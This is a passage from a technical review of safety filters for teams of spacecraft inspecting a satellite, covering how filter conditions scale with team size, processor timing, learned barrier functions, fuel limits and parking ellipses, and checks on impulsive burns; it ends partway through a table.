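In Xu and colleagues' traffic test, the central filter took six times as long to compute as a separate filter on each car. Adding vehicles would widen that gap. Each deputy that joins adds a few conditions to a separate filter, but it adds conditions to a central filter for every new pair it forms, and a twentieth deputy forms 19 new pairs. The neural network on each deputy stays the same size because its observation has a fixed number of inputs.

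### Counting the conditions

The 2023 rules set 8 limits for each deputy and 3 for each pair, leaving aside the cap on fuel. A team of $N$ deputies has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so a central filter has to satisfy

$$8N + \frac{3N(N-1)}{2}$$

conditions while choosing $3N$ thrusts. A separate filter has the 8 limits of its own deputy and 3 more for each teammate, or $8 + 3(N-1)$ in all, and it always chooses 3 thrusts. The totals below are simple arithmetic from the rules. Dunlap and colleagues tested only teams of five.

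| Deputies | Pairs | Central filter | Each separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19 conditions on 6 thrusts | 11 conditions on 3 thrusts |
| 5 | 10 | 70 on 15 | 20 on 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 215 on 30 | 35 on 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 730 on 60 | 65 on 3 |

With seven or more deputies, the pair conditions outnumber the individual ones. Giving each deputy its own filter would spread the work over several computers but wouldn't reduce the total, because both members of a pair would check the same limits. For twenty deputies, the filters would process 1,300 conditions in total across twenty computers.

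Each new teammate adds three conditions to a separate filter but gives it no new thruster to meet them. With five deputies, the separate filter already failed from 9 percent of starts in the 2023 test. A central filter gains three thrusts with each deputy, and each pair condition involves only six thrusts. At twenty deputies, at least 90 percent of the coefficients in its conditions are therefore zero, so a solver that skips zeros could save much of the computation.

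The growth also depends on which rules the designer keeps. The later study with learned deputies has 13 limits per deputy, counting each axis separately, but only one per pair. With five deputies, a central filter would enforce 75 conditions, slightly more than under the 2023 rules. With twenty, it would enforce 450 instead of 730.

### Running out of room before running out of computing power

In a large team, the pairwise Sun rule could leave the deputies with no positions that satisfy every rule, a problem that a faster processor cannot fix. The rule's 30-degree cones exclude about 13 percent of the directions between two deputies, so a randomly placed pair satisfies it with probability $\cos 30^\circ$, or about 0.87.

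If the deputies were placed at random and the pairs were independent, the chance that every pair satisfied the rule would be 0.87 raised to the power of the number of pairs. The last column repeats the estimate for 20 degrees, the angle the later study used for each deputy's own sensor.

| Deputies | Pairs | All pairs clear at 30° | All pairs clear at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 87% | 94% |
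| 5 | 10 | 24% | 54% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.15% | 6% |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 in 740 billion | about 1 in 140,000 |

Independence is only a rough assumption. If B is almost directly sunward of A, and C is almost directly sunward of B, then C is also almost directly sunward of A, so violations tend to come in groups. The true chance for twenty deputies is therefore probably higher than the table gives. It can't exceed 24 percent at 30 degrees, because twenty deputies can form ten pairs with no deputy in common, and random placement makes those pairs independent.

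For their tests, Dunlap and colleagues drew random starting arrangements and replaced any that already broke a rule. By this estimate, that method might discard three out of four arrangements of five deputies because of the Sun rule alone. With twenty deputies, it might never produce a usable arrangement, and the tester would have to construct one.

Real deputies don't fly at random, and some arrangements satisfy the rule for any number of them. In the simplest, every deputy is in a plane that faces the Sun, so all the lines between them are at right angles to the sunlight. The deputies can also leave the plane, as long as a surface no steeper than 60 degrees to it could pass through all of them. For example, they could all fly at the same distance from the chief and within 60 degrees of the Sun's direction as seen from the chief. They would have well-lit views, but only from a quarter of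 the sphere around it.

Natural motion can help maintain such an arrangement. Under the linear model, a deputy on a closed orbit around the chief moves in the same direction as the Sun's apparent motion and with the same period. If the line between two such deputies starts at right angles to the Sun, it stays at least 50 degrees from the Sun throughout the orbit without thrust. If the line starts pointing at the Sun, it lines up with the Sun again every half orbit, so the pair keeps breaking the rule until one of them maneuvers. The Sun rule therefore sets no maximum team size, but it makes it hard for a large team to spread evenly around the chief.

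### Computing time on spacecraft processors

Spacecraft processors are slower than ordinary ones because they have to withstand radiation. Hobbs and colleagues report that in the STARS tests, the networks and most filter configurations always ran in under 2 milliseconds on both commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. They cite a 2025 conference version of a timing study. The 2024 version of that study gives longer times for the commercial boards.

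*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes that earlier version, which covers a single deputy. Its filter enforces six conditions, none involving a second deputy: separation from the chief, maximum range, the speed rule and a speed limit on each of the three axes. The tests used three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, with at least 1,000 different states for each configuration. The times in the table are for the filter alone, which received random commands instead of a network's output.

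| Filter | Radiation-tolerant: typical | Radiation-tolerant: slowest | Commercial boards: typical | Commercial boards: slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing filter with the safe set written as formulas | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 2.8 to 6.9 ms | 148 ms |
| Optimizing filter that simulates a backup maneuver | 0.5 to 5.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 5.6 to 35 ms | 543 ms |
| Discrete-time filter | 3.9 to 15 ms | 60 s (cutoff) | 14 to 36 ms | 579 ms |

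Much of the radiation-tolerant processor's speed advantage probably came from its software. It ran compiled C++ code, while the boards ran Python and passed messages through a robotics framework. The neural network added little computing time, typically about 0.025 milliseconds on the radiation-tolerant processor and around 1 millisecond on the boards.

Even with only six conditions, the type of filter greatly affected computing time. A discrete-time filter calculates where the deputy will be at the next step, which usually makes its conditions nonlinear and requires a slower solver. On the radiation-tolerant processor, some runs reached the 60-second cutoff. Dunlap and colleagues recommend the first filter in the table, the kind used in their inspection studies, wherever it can run fast enough. They estimate that an inspection needs at most ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds.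 In its slowest result on a commercial board, this filter took longer than 100 milliseconds but would fit the one-second cycle of the learned-deputy study.

How quickly these times rise with the number of deputies is an open question for a central filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured the increase for simulated robots moving in a plane. Their central filter took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, on one thread of an ordinary processor. By the same kind of count as above, it had 21 conditions on 6 commands for three robots and 310 on 40 for twenty. The time rose 56-fold while the team grew less than sevenfold, slightly faster than the square of the team's size.

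The computation for a single deputy could typically take about 140 times longer on the slowest commercial board, and about 8,000 times longer on the radiation-tolerant processor, and still finish within a one-second cycle. A central filter for twenty deputies could plausibly fit within that cycle too, although it would have more than twice as many conditions as the filter for twenty robots and would share the processor with other software. The timing study did not include radiation-hardened processors, which long missions in harsh orbits need. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these processors are often a decade or more behind computers on the ground.

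### Leaving out distant pairs

Two deputies that are far enough apart cannot reach the edge of their collision limit before the filter runs again, so the filter can leave that limit out until they come closer. At the highest closing speed the 2023 speed limits allow, two deputies can reach that edge only within about 48 meters of each other. If the filter runs once a second, they can close another 3.5 meters between checks, so the filter must include every pair within about 52 meters. A designer would add a margin for position errors and late messages.

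A pair that reached this range at full speed would have to brake immediately and almost as hard as possible. A longer range would allow gentler braking. Allowing for a deputy that has lost thrust would require a range of about 90 meters and the stricter form of the collision limit, which relies on only one deputy braking. The range also assumes that the deputies stay within the speed limits. The later study allows higher speeds and gives its speed limits slack, so it would need a longer range.

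The filter could instead check whether each pair's condition can affect its output. Two deputies thrusting toward each other with all their thrusters contribute at most 0.29 meters per second squared. If the fixed part of the pair's condition, $c$, is larger than that, no available command can violate the condition, so the filter can omit it without changing the output. With $\gamma$ at 0.05 per second, two deputies at rest relative to each other pass this test when they are more than about 117 meters apart, but two approaching each other at top speed must be more than about 350 meters apart.

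Twenty deputies spread evenly at 100 meters from the chief would be about 80 meters from their nearest neighbors, so a filter with a 52-meter range could leave out all 190 collision conditions. Under the 2023 rules, however, 540 of the 730 conditions would remain, because distance does not make the other two pair rules irrelevant:

- The drift rule looks 500 seconds ahead. Two deputies closing at top speed cover 1,730 meters in that time, and no two deputies can be more than 2,000 meters apart.
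- The Sun rule depends only on direction, so it applies at any distance.

The Sun rule could instead apply only when one deputy is looking at another. If each deputy looks at no more than one teammate at a time, twenty deputies need at most 20 Sun conditions instead of 190. The filter would then have to check the Sun's direction before a deputy turned to a new teammate, and the deputy might have to wait for a safe view.

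In the later study, collision avoidance is the only rule that applies to pairs of deputies. Leaving out distant pairs would reduce the conditions for twenty well-separated deputies from 450 to 260, and the total would then grow only in proportion to the number of deputies. The reduction disappears when deputies gather, which is also when the filter has the most conflicts to resolve, so a designer still has to provide enough computing power for that case.

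### Assigning orbits in advance

Mission planners can also resolve most conflicts between deputies before the flight by assigning each deputy its own orbit around the chief, chosen to stay clear of the others. Each deputy's separate filter then only has to keep it close to its assigned orbit. If one extra condition can express this, each separate filter has 9 conditions regardless of team size, and a central filter for twenty deputies has 180.

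The planners still have to compare the orbits in pairs, but they do so once on the ground instead of every second in flight. Fifty candidate orbits would require 1,225 comparisons. The required separation between orbits depends on their shape and on how accurately the deputies can hold them.

*Resilient Multi-Agent Collaborative Spacecraft Inspection* (2022) uses assigned orbits to protect an inspection against failures. Its algorithm samples sets of orbits and scores each by the information the team would gain and the control effort it would need. It then identifies which failures would damage the inspection most for a given number of lost spacecraft, and searches for orbits that still perform well after them. The computation grows linearly with the number of spacecraft and orbits. The simulated test used five CubeSats in low Earth orbit.

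Confining a deputy to its orbit makes it less flexible, since it can't move over for a closer look at damage or take the shortest route to an unseen patch. If it changes orbit, it may cross the paths of its teammates, so the filter has to check the pair conditions again until the transfer is over. A learned controller would also have less to decide, perhaps only which orbit to use next and when to change.

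HelioSwarm, a planned NASA mission, will leave even less to its spacecraft. Operators on the ground will compute every spacecraft's plan and send the plans to a central hub spacecraft, which will pass them on. In *Multi-Agent Swarm State of the Art Report*, Adams, Smith and colleagues (2026) cite HelioSwarm as a system of many spacecraft that is neither autonomous nor distributed. They found that very few missions have flown with several spacecraft making coordinated decisions for themselves.

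### Learned barriers for large teams

The filter studies for spacecraft inspection use at most five deputies, whether the controller is learned or conventional. Evidence about larger teams comes from ground robots and drones, mostly in simulation. These vehicles can usually stop and wait, but a deputy near the chief generally has to use fuel to do so.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate pair conditions with a single learned barrier function for each robot. The function is a graph neural network, which treats robots as points in a graph and links those within sensing range. The same small network processes each neighbor's relative position, and a weighted sum combines the results, with more weight on the neighbors that matter most. The output is one value of $h$, however many neighbors the robot has. A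 second graph network chooses the robot's command, so the robot doesn't solve an optimization problem during operation.

To train the barrier, the algorithm simulates the current controller 32 steps ahead. It labels starting states that lead to a collision as unsafe and the rest as safe. It then adjusts the barrier network to give positive values in the safe states and negative values in the unsafe ones, and penalizes it wherever $h$ falls faster than the barrier condition allows. The algorithm trains the command network at the same time.

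The networks trained with eight robots and eight obstacles, then controlled 256 and 1,024 simulated robots in a plane and in three dimensions without retraining. They had higher safety rates than an earlier graph-based method that used a fixed controller and short-term optimization, and the advantage grew as obstacles were added. Eight small drones also crossed to the opposite side of a circle without colliding, including in a test with a large moving obstacle unlike any in training.

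The safety rate is the share of robots that never collide, so a rate of 99 percent among 1,024 robots would mean that about ten had collided. The mathematical guarantee also requires a barrier function that meets the safety conditions everywhere, but training only encourages the network to meet them in the states it samples. A learned barrier would reduce a deputy's computation, but it would replace a formula that engineers can check with another neural network that they would have to verify.

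The sensing range must also be chosen carefully. The robots detected each other at 0.5 meters in the plane and 1 meter in three dimensions, five to ten times the distance at which they would collide. The same ratio would give deputies with a 10-meter limit a sensing range of 50 to 100 meters. That would cover the stopping distance under the 2023 speed limits only if the range were at the upper end or both deputies could brake, and it would be far too short for the 500-second drift rule.

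### Training networks to fly without a filter

Gadipudi and colleagues use a central filter only during training, to keep the simulated robots from colliding. After training, each robot flies with its own copy of the network, using only what it senses nearby.

Robots trained with the filter collided in 98 percent of test runs when it was switched off. Their training used a standard method that credits rewards to the requested commands, even those the filter had replaced. This result directly measures dependence on a filter, which the studies of learned deputies left open, although those deputies were trained with a different algorithm.

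Gadipudi and colleagues change the training in two ways. First, the network learns from the commands that the filter actually sent to the robots, so dangerous requests get no credit. Second, they construct states in which robots are close together or about to hit an obstacle, calculate the filter's correction for each, and train the network to copy it. Ordinary training contains few such states because the filter prevents them. With only the first change, collisions still occurred in 8 percent of runs with three robots and in every run with sixteen.

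With both changes and local sensing, the networks had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs with one or three robots. A network trained with three robots also controlled larger teams without retraining, and had no collisions with up to eight robots. With randomly placed starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1 percent of runs with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3 percent with twenty. The network took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at every team size. The central filter took 0.3 milliseconds with three robots, so removing it saves time only in larger teams. In 17 of 18 flights without a filter, by teams of three and five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

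Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how far imperfect copying can take a robot past its safety margin. Suppose the network's errors let $h$ fall faster than the barrier condition allows, but never by more than $\nu$:

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h - \nu.$$

Once $h$ falls to $-\nu/\alpha$, the right side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall further. If $h$ is a distance, $\nu$ is 0.01 meters per second and $\alpha$ is 0.05 per second, the robot can enter its margin by at most 0.2 meters, however long it operates. A designer could add at least that much to the required separation.

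This result applies to robots that command their velocity directly. For robots that command acceleration, as deputies do, the bound includes an error from the length of the time step that can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests for that case. Their estimate of collision probability also assumes that the artificial training states adequately cover the states the robots will encounter, which becomes harder to ensure as the team grows.

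Collisions in 3.3 percent of runs would be far too many near a working satellite. Without a filter, engineers would also have to re-verify the network's safety every time they retrained it. They could instead train each deputy's network to copy the filter and still keep the filter in flight. The filter would then have fewer commands to correct, and on the commercial boards it typically ran faster with a trained network's commands than with random ones. Nobody has reported testing this combination on a team of more than five deputies.

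## Fuel limits and parking orbits

The filter enforces every limit described so far by changing a deputy's thrust or torque. A limit on total fuel is different because each thrust correction uses fuel. In 2023, Dunlap and colleagues capped each deputy's delta-v at 20 meters per second but left this cap out of the optimizing filter. A separate switching filter enforces the cap by sending a deputy that is running low on fuel to a parking ellipse, a closed path around the chief where it needs no more fuel.

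### Why fuel doesn't fit the barrier form

The 2023 study measures fuel by adding up the thrust along all three axes:

$$\Delta v = \int \frac{|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|}{m}\,dt.$$

A deputy at full thrust on every axis uses 0.25 meters per second of delta-v each second, so it reaches the cap in 80 seconds.

The obvious barrier function is the fuel that remains, $h = 20 - \Delta v$. The barrier condition then limits total thrust:

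$$\frac{|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|}{m} \leq \gamma h.$$

With $\gamma$ again at 0.05 per second, a deputy with more than 5 meters per second of delta-v left can thrust freely. With 1 meter per second left, its thrusters may supply only 0.05 meters per second squared in total. But at the edge of its collision limit, it has to brake at about 0.078 meters per second squared, so no command satisfies both conditions. When no fuel is left, the fuel condition forbids all thrust, even to avoid the chief.

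Slack variables don't solve the problem. If the fuel condition has slack and the collision conditions don't, the filter will exceed the cap whenever it has to avoid a collision, so the cap is no longer guaranteed. If the fuel condition has no slack, the deputy may run out of permitted thrust while on a collision course.

A deputy that gets too close to the chief can fly away, but it can't recover spent fuel. It therefore has to move to a path that needs no further corrections while it still has enough fuel to get there.

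### A fuel penalty is only a preference

The later study with learned deputies has no fuel limit in its filter. Dunlap and colleagues rely instead on a fuel penalty in the reward. Using 20 meters per second subtracts 2 from the reward, twice the total value of all the points on the chief. This gives the network a strong incentive to save fuel, but it does not prevent a deputy from using more than that.

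The network also has no way to use fuel more sparingly as the supply runs low. Its inputs include battery charge and temperature but not the fuel used so far. The penalty for the twenty-first meter per second of delta-v is the same as for the first, and the simulated thrusters never run out of fuel.

The three learned deputies in the sample flight stayed far below the 2023 cap. The single deputy trained with a filter averaged 15.9 meters per second, so some of its flights may well have exceeded 20 meters per second.

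In the STARS interface, Hobbs and colleagues also let operators choose a network trained to save fuel over a more aggressive one. The team tested a method that lets an operator change the relative importance of fuel and other goals during a mission. It used much less fuel than their baseline networks and still inspected well, but they did not consider it mature enough for the interface. Both approaches change how much fuel a deputy tends to use, but guaranteeing a maximum still requires a limit in the filter.

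### Switching before the limit

The fuel filter from 2023 works as follows:

1. It keeps a running total of the deputy's delta-v.
2. It simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over now and steered the deputy to a parking ellipse.
3. If the total would stay within 20 meters per second throughout the simulated period, the primary controller keeps control.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over and steers the deputy to the ellipse.
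5. The backup controller stays in charge until some specified condition is met, which makes this a latched filter.

The deputy usually needs only a small reserve. Suppose it is 100 meters above the chief and flying forward at 0.41 meters per second, the fastest the speed rule allows there. It would have to change its velocity by about 0.61 meters per second to park, so the filter would switch when the deputy had used about 19.4 meters per second of velocity change.

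A designer should add a fuel margin because the filter predicts from the deputy's present state and leaves out the command the deputy is about to carry out. If the filter checks once a second, that command could use 0.25 meters per second of delta-v, and undoing it could use as much again. The prediction must also cover enough time for the backup controller to finish the maneuver.

Latching prevents chatter. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) reports chatter in a switching filter without a latch. When fuel is limited, each switch between controllers could use part of the reserve.

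The backup controller is a version of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller that balances tracking errors against control effort. It calculates the velocity that would put the deputy on a parking ellipse from its current position, rather than pulling the deputy toward a particular place. Because this target velocity changes as the deputy moves, the controller also corrects for errors that build up over time.

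Dunlap and colleagues tested the fuel filter with one deputy in a 7,000-second simulation. A conventional controller tried to use as much fuel as possible. The filter switched before the deputy reached 20 meters per second, the deputy settled on an ellipse around the chief, and its thrust fell to zero. The simulation lasted only 1.14 orbits, long enough for little more than one trip around the ellipse. The test did not include a learned controller, and the learned deputies had no fuel filter, so neither study shows how a learned controller and the fuel filter would work together.

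### The velocities that close the path

The parking condition follows from the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. Without thrust, the along-track equation is $\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x}$. Integrating it once shows that

$$\dot{y} + 2nx = C,$$

where $C$ is constant. Substituting this into the radial equation gives

$$\ddot{x} = -n^2x + 2nC.$$

The deputy's height therefore oscillates once per orbit around $2C/n$, and its average along-track velocity is $-3C$. It drifts steadily away unless $C$ is zero, so the first requirement is

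$$\dot{y} = -2nx.$$

The deputy then follows the path

$$x = b\cos(nt + \varphi), \qquad y = y_c - 2b\sin(nt + \varphi),$$

where $\varphi$, the phase, sets where on the path it starts. This is an ellipse twice as long in the direction of flight as it is high, with its center at a distance $y_c$ ahead of the chief. Differentiating $x$ gives $\dot{x} = n(y - y_c)/2$. To center the ellipse on the chief, $y_c$ must be zero, which gives the second requirement:

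$$\dot{x} = \frac{n}{2}y.$$

Motion perpendicular to the orbital plane needs no condition, because it already repeats once per orbit.

In the 2023 study, Dunlap and colleagues define the ellipse in equation 38 with a sign error, giving the radial velocity as $-ny/2$ instead of $ny/2$. The sign is correct in equation 41, which gives the target for their backup controller, and in the 2021 docking study. With the wrong sign, the path would still close, but a deputy 100 meters ahead of the chief would circle a point 200 meters ahead of it, not the chief itself.

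For a deputy at rest 100 meters above the chief, the required radial velocity is zero and the required along-track velocity is

$$-2 \times 0.001027 \times 100 \approx -0.21 \text{ m/s}.$$

The deputy can reach this speed with 2.5 seconds of full backward thrust, using about 1 percent of the 20-meter-per-second cap. It then flies around the chief once per orbit, reaching 100 meters above and below it and 200 meters ahead and behind.

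### Limits that a parked deputy may break

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that a parking ellipse may not satisfy every limit. An ellipse that extends more than about 487 meters above its center requires a speed greater than the 1 meter per second allowed along each axis. If it extends more than 500 meters above its center, its ends also lie beyond the 1,000-meter maximum range.

Whether a deputy can meet the Sun rule depends on where it parks. Seen from the chief, a deputy parked in the orbital plane keeps pace with the Sun, so the angle between them varies by less than 20 degrees either side of its average. If the deputy parks directly across the chief from the Sun, the Sun will therefore stay in view of its chief-pointing sensor for the whole orbit, unless the deputy can turn the sensor away.

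An inspector that parks on the sunward side of the chief has the sun behind it and sees one side of the chief after another while each is lit. It can therefore keep inspecting without using fuel, although it may never see the chief's top and bottom well. Aurand and colleagues note that restricting inspectors to such orbits can make an inspection take longer and require more spacecraft.

A more serious problem is that a small ellipse can bring a deputy too close to the chief. For a deputy at $(x, y)$, the height of the ellipse from its center is

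$$b = \sqrt{x^2 + \frac{y^2}{4}},$$

and this is also the deputy's smallest distance from the chief if it stays in the orbital plane.

Suppose a deputy is at rest 18 meters directly ahead of the chief, 8 meters outside the 10-meter limit. The parking condition requires a radial velocity of 9 millimeters per second, which puts the deputy on an ellipse around the chief with semi-axes of 18 and 9 meters. The deputy will cross the 10-meter limit after about 1,250 seconds and pass 9 meters from the chief a quarter of an orbit after parking. The 2023 model counts this as a collision because each spacecraft has a collision radius of 5 meters. The 500-second drift rule would not detect the problem when the deputy parked.

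Dunlap and colleagues write that a parked deputy can at least stay clear of the chief. In the orbital plane, this is true only if $b$ is at least 10 meters. A deputy directly ahead of or behind the chief must therefore be at least 20 meters away when it parks, or 30 meters under the later study's 15-meter limit.

In this example, the deputy would have been safer if the backup controller had done nothing, because under the linear model a deputy at rest directly ahead of the chief stays there. A better backup controller could leave it there or first move it far enough away to enter a larger ellipse. In the 2021 docking study, the backup controller chose from a list of ellipses that met the speed limits. A designer could also require the ellipses on such a list to have a minimum size.

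### Parking several deputies

Neither study tests several deputies retiring together. The spacing they would need can be derived from the linear model, but the following derivation is from neither study.

The parking conditions are linear. If two deputies both satisfy them, so does the difference between their positions and velocities:

$$\dot{x}_i - \dot{x}_j = \frac{n}{2}(y_i - y_j), \qquad \dot{y}_i - \dot{y}_j = -2n(x_i - x_j).$$

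Seen from one parked deputy, the other therefore also follows an ellipse twice as long as it is high. The smaller semi-axis of this relative ellipse is

$$b_{ij} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + \frac{(y_i - y_j)^2}{4}}.$$

The two deputies never come closer than $b_{ij}$, and motion out of the orbital plane can only increase the distance. They therefore stay at least 10 meters apart if $b_{ij}$ is at least 10 meters.

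On a map with all along-track distances halved, each parked deputy moves around a circle centered on the chief, and all the deputies turn in the same direction at the same rate. The distances between them on the map never change, so it is enough to check once that every deputy is at least 10 meters on the map from every other deputy and from the chief.

When two deputies share an ellipse, they are on the same circle on the map, separated by a phase angle $\Delta\varphi$. The requirement becomes

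$$2b\sin\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} \geq 10.$$

| Shared ellipse (semi-axes) | Smallest phase difference | Time between deputies | Most deputies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m by 100 m | 11.5° | 195 s | 31 |
| 100 m by 200 m | 5.7° | 97 s | 62 |
| 200 m by 400 m | 2.9° | 49 s | 125 |

The table includes no margin for errors, so real spacing would have to be wider. Neighbors are closest together at the far ends of the ellipse, ahead of and behind the chief, and twice as far apart at the top and bottom.

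There is plenty of room for a team of five, but the 2023 backup controller calculates each deputy's ellipse from that deputy's own position, without checking whether the place is free. Two deputies 18 meters apart in the along-track direction meet the 10-meter separation limit, but if both park at that moment, they will later pass within 9 meters of each other. A central filter could check for this before either one parks and move one of them slightly.

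Deputies still inspecting would also have to treat a parked teammate that has no fuel the same way they treat the chief, using the stricter collision limit for an obstacle that can't brake.

### Drift away from the ellipse

A parking ellipse closes exactly only under the linear model, and a small velocity error makes it drift. If the along-track velocity is wrong by 1 millimeter per second, the center of the ellipse moves about 18 meters per orbit. At that rate, one end of a 100-by-200-meter ellipse would reach the chief after about eleven orbits, or less than 19 hours.

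The Earth's flattened shape, air drag and the pressure of sunlight also disturb the ellipse, because they can affect the deputy and the chief differently. McKeen and Manchester (2026), in *Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters*, included all three in simulations of 81 satellites flying at least 100 meters apart. After one satellite lost formation control, it stayed at least 35 meters from the others for 1.6 days in 99 percent of trials. When the failure also changed its velocity by 5 centimeters per second, that period fell to about 20 minutes. The times would be different for a small deputy, because these satellites were designed for computing in orbit rather than inspection and have large solar panels that make them unusually sensitive to drag and sunlight.

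A tilted ellipse offers better protection. A deputy that stays in the orbital plane crosses the chief's height twice per orbit, and only its along-track distance, which drift can remove, prevents a collision. The deputy can instead oscillate out of the plane, with its motion timed so that it is farthest to the side whenever it crosses the chief's height. It then circles the chief's line of flight and stays clear even if the ellipse drifts along that line. An oscillation of 100 meters to each side needs a sideways velocity of only about 0.1 meters per second. Guffanti and D'Amico report that two-spacecraft missions such as GRACE and TanDEM-X used this kind of separation.

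The 2023 backup controller does not change the deputy's out-of-plane motion, so a parked deputy gets this protection only by chance. The protection also fades over time. In the orbit McKeen and Manchester studied, the Earth's flattened shape can shift the relative timing of the two motions by a quarter of a cycle in about 28 days, enough to remove the protection completely.

Designers can also require more than 10 meters of clearance. Guffanti and D'Amico calculate an upper bound on how much the neglected forces could change the clearance over a chosen period, and add it to the requirement as a margin. The margin must be larger for a longer parking period.

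A parked deputy will eventually need to correct its parking ellipse. Dunlap and colleagues define the fuel cap as a limit for either the mission or the spacecraft's whole life. If the cap covers only the mission, the tank can hold extra fuel for these corrections, but with a lifetime cap the deputy may have almost no fuel left.

A deputy without fuel might still be able to adjust its path by turning. In McKeen and Manchester's simulations, satellites controlled their motion within the orbital plane without thrust by tilting up to 20 degrees to change the effects of drag and sunlight. The effect would be much weaker for a 12-kilogram deputy with 0.06 square meters of solar panels, because the simulated satellites have about 36 times as much area per kilogram.

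## Checking impulsive burns one deputy at a time

A deputy on a parking ellipse can switch off its thrusters without risking a collision. Stephenson and Schaub try to make this true for the whole inspection. Their deputies make a short burn, drift, and then burn again. Before each burn, a safety filter called a shield checks it and changes it as little as possible so that the deputy would never hit the chief or another deputy if the thrusters never fired again.

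Each burn can change a deputy's velocity by up to 1 meter per second in any direction, and each deputy has 10 meters per second of delta-v for the whole task. The network chooses the burn and how long to drift afterward. *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, an earlier single-deputy study by Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, reports that burns were typically hundreds to thousands of seconds apart.

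Because the drift times vary, the deputies choose actions at different moments. *Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making*, a tutorial also from the University of Colorado's AVS Lab, explains how training handles this. When one spacecraft needs a new action, the software discards the network's output for any spacecraft still carrying out its previous action.

### Why the deputies don't have to split the braking

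The separate filters in the 2023 study had to allow for thrust that other deputies might apply at any second, so the designer had to divide each pairwise condition in advance. This division is unnecessary when deputies burn one at a time and drift between burns. When deputy A is about to burn, the others are drifting, and A's shield can calculate their paths from their present positions and velocities. Only A is about to change its path, so A's shield alone has to keep them apart. When B burns later, its shield does the same, with A now among the drifting deputies.

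If the network requests a burn $\Delta v$, the shield looks for the smallest correction $\delta$ that satisfies the limits:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\Delta v+\delta\rVert \leq 1 \text{ m/s and a safe drift path.}$$

Canceling the burn by setting $\delta = -\Delta v$ is always a solution. The deputy then stays on its old path. Its own shield approved that path at the last burn, and every deputy that has burned since has had to keep clear of it.

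This removes the conflict that can leave separate filters without a command. A deputy between two others may have to brake in opposite directions at once, but here it can keep drifting. The argument holds for any number of deputies. The deputies' backup plan of doing nothing resembles the one Xu and colleagues developed for cars, which is to brake.

A deputy that loses thrust while drifting also causes no new danger, because it stays on the path that the others' shields already use in their checks. Under the braking limits, a deputy instead relies on its neighbor being able to brake.

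The method depends on burns being short and infrequent. It would not suit the learned deputies that can thrust continuously, because their drift paths would be out of date within seconds. It also favors whichever deputy moves first. A deputy on a good viewing path keeps it until it burns to leave, and the others have to plan around it. Canceling a burn keeps a deputy safe but doesn't help it finish the inspection.

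### Checking the next four orbits

The shield uses a linear model of motion relative to an elliptical orbit, since the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations cover only circular ones. The model gives a drifting deputy's position at any future time directly. To cover the next four orbits, the shield could check every few seconds, but each check adds a constraint to the optimization. Stephenson and Schaub instead add time points only where they are needed:

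1. For each of the other spacecraft, the shield starts with time points 500 seconds apart over four orbits.
2. It finds the smallest correction that keeps the deputy outside the other spacecraft's keep-out zones at all these times and satisfies a separate condition for the period after the fourth orbit.
3. It checks whether the deputy could cut through a zone between two time points.
4. If so, it adds points there, keeps the old ones and solves the problem again.
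5. It stops when every gap is short enough.

The test in step 3 compares distance with speed. If $R_i$ is the distance to the keep-out zone at time $t_i$, $v_i$ is the relative speed and $\varepsilon$ is the deepest intrusion the designer will accept, the next time point must satisfy

$$t_{i+1} - t_i \leq \frac{R_i + \varepsilon}{\max(v_i, v_{i+1})}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is ignored, a deputy 200 meters from the zone and moving at 0.2 meters per second could go 1,000 seconds without a check, so the original spacing is enough. At 10 meters and the same speed, the limit is 50 seconds. The rule uses the higher of the speeds at the two ends of the gap between checks, so it could miss a brief peak between them. Stephenson and Schaub consider this acceptable because relative speeds change slowly in orbit.

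Keeping the old time points prevents chatter. Without them, the shield could switch back and forth between two solutions, each of which looked safe only because the shield had dropped the time points that ruled it out.

The shield took 0.079 seconds on average, and 0.056 percent of checks took more than 1.5 seconds. The single-deputy version, which used a fixed time step, averaged about 1 second. If the shield hasn't found an answer by the planned burn time, the deputy can keep drifting and try again later.

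The guidance planned for CAPSTONE 02, the mission in lunar orbit, works similarly. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* describes how the guidance designs a burn, checks the resulting drift path, adds a constraint wherever the path is unsafe and solves the problem again.

### After the fourth orbit

No list of time points can cover all future time, so the shield also needs a condition on the long-term drift. The circular case is easiest to follow. A drifting deputy flies a loop whose center is at an average height $x_c$ above the chief and slides along the chief's line of flight:

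$$y_c(t) = y_c(0) - \tfrac{3}{2}\,n\,x_c\,t.$$

The loop slides back about 9.4 meters per orbit for each meter of its average height. Like a parking ellipse, a loop that reaches a height $b$ above its center extends $2b$ ahead of and behind its center.

The shield accepts two kinds of long-term motion. If $x_c$ is zero, the loop is closed and repeats every orbit, so the four-orbit check has already covered it. Otherwise, the loop drifts, and all of it must be past the chief's keep-out zone and moving away by the end of the fourth orbit. The loop's center must then be at least $R + 2b$ from the chief in the direction of drift, where $R$ is the zone's radius.

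For the loop in the table, with $b$ = 50 meters and a 10-meter zone, the center must be at least 110 meters away.

| Average height | Center of loop now | Center after four orbits | Long-term condition |
|---|---|---|---|
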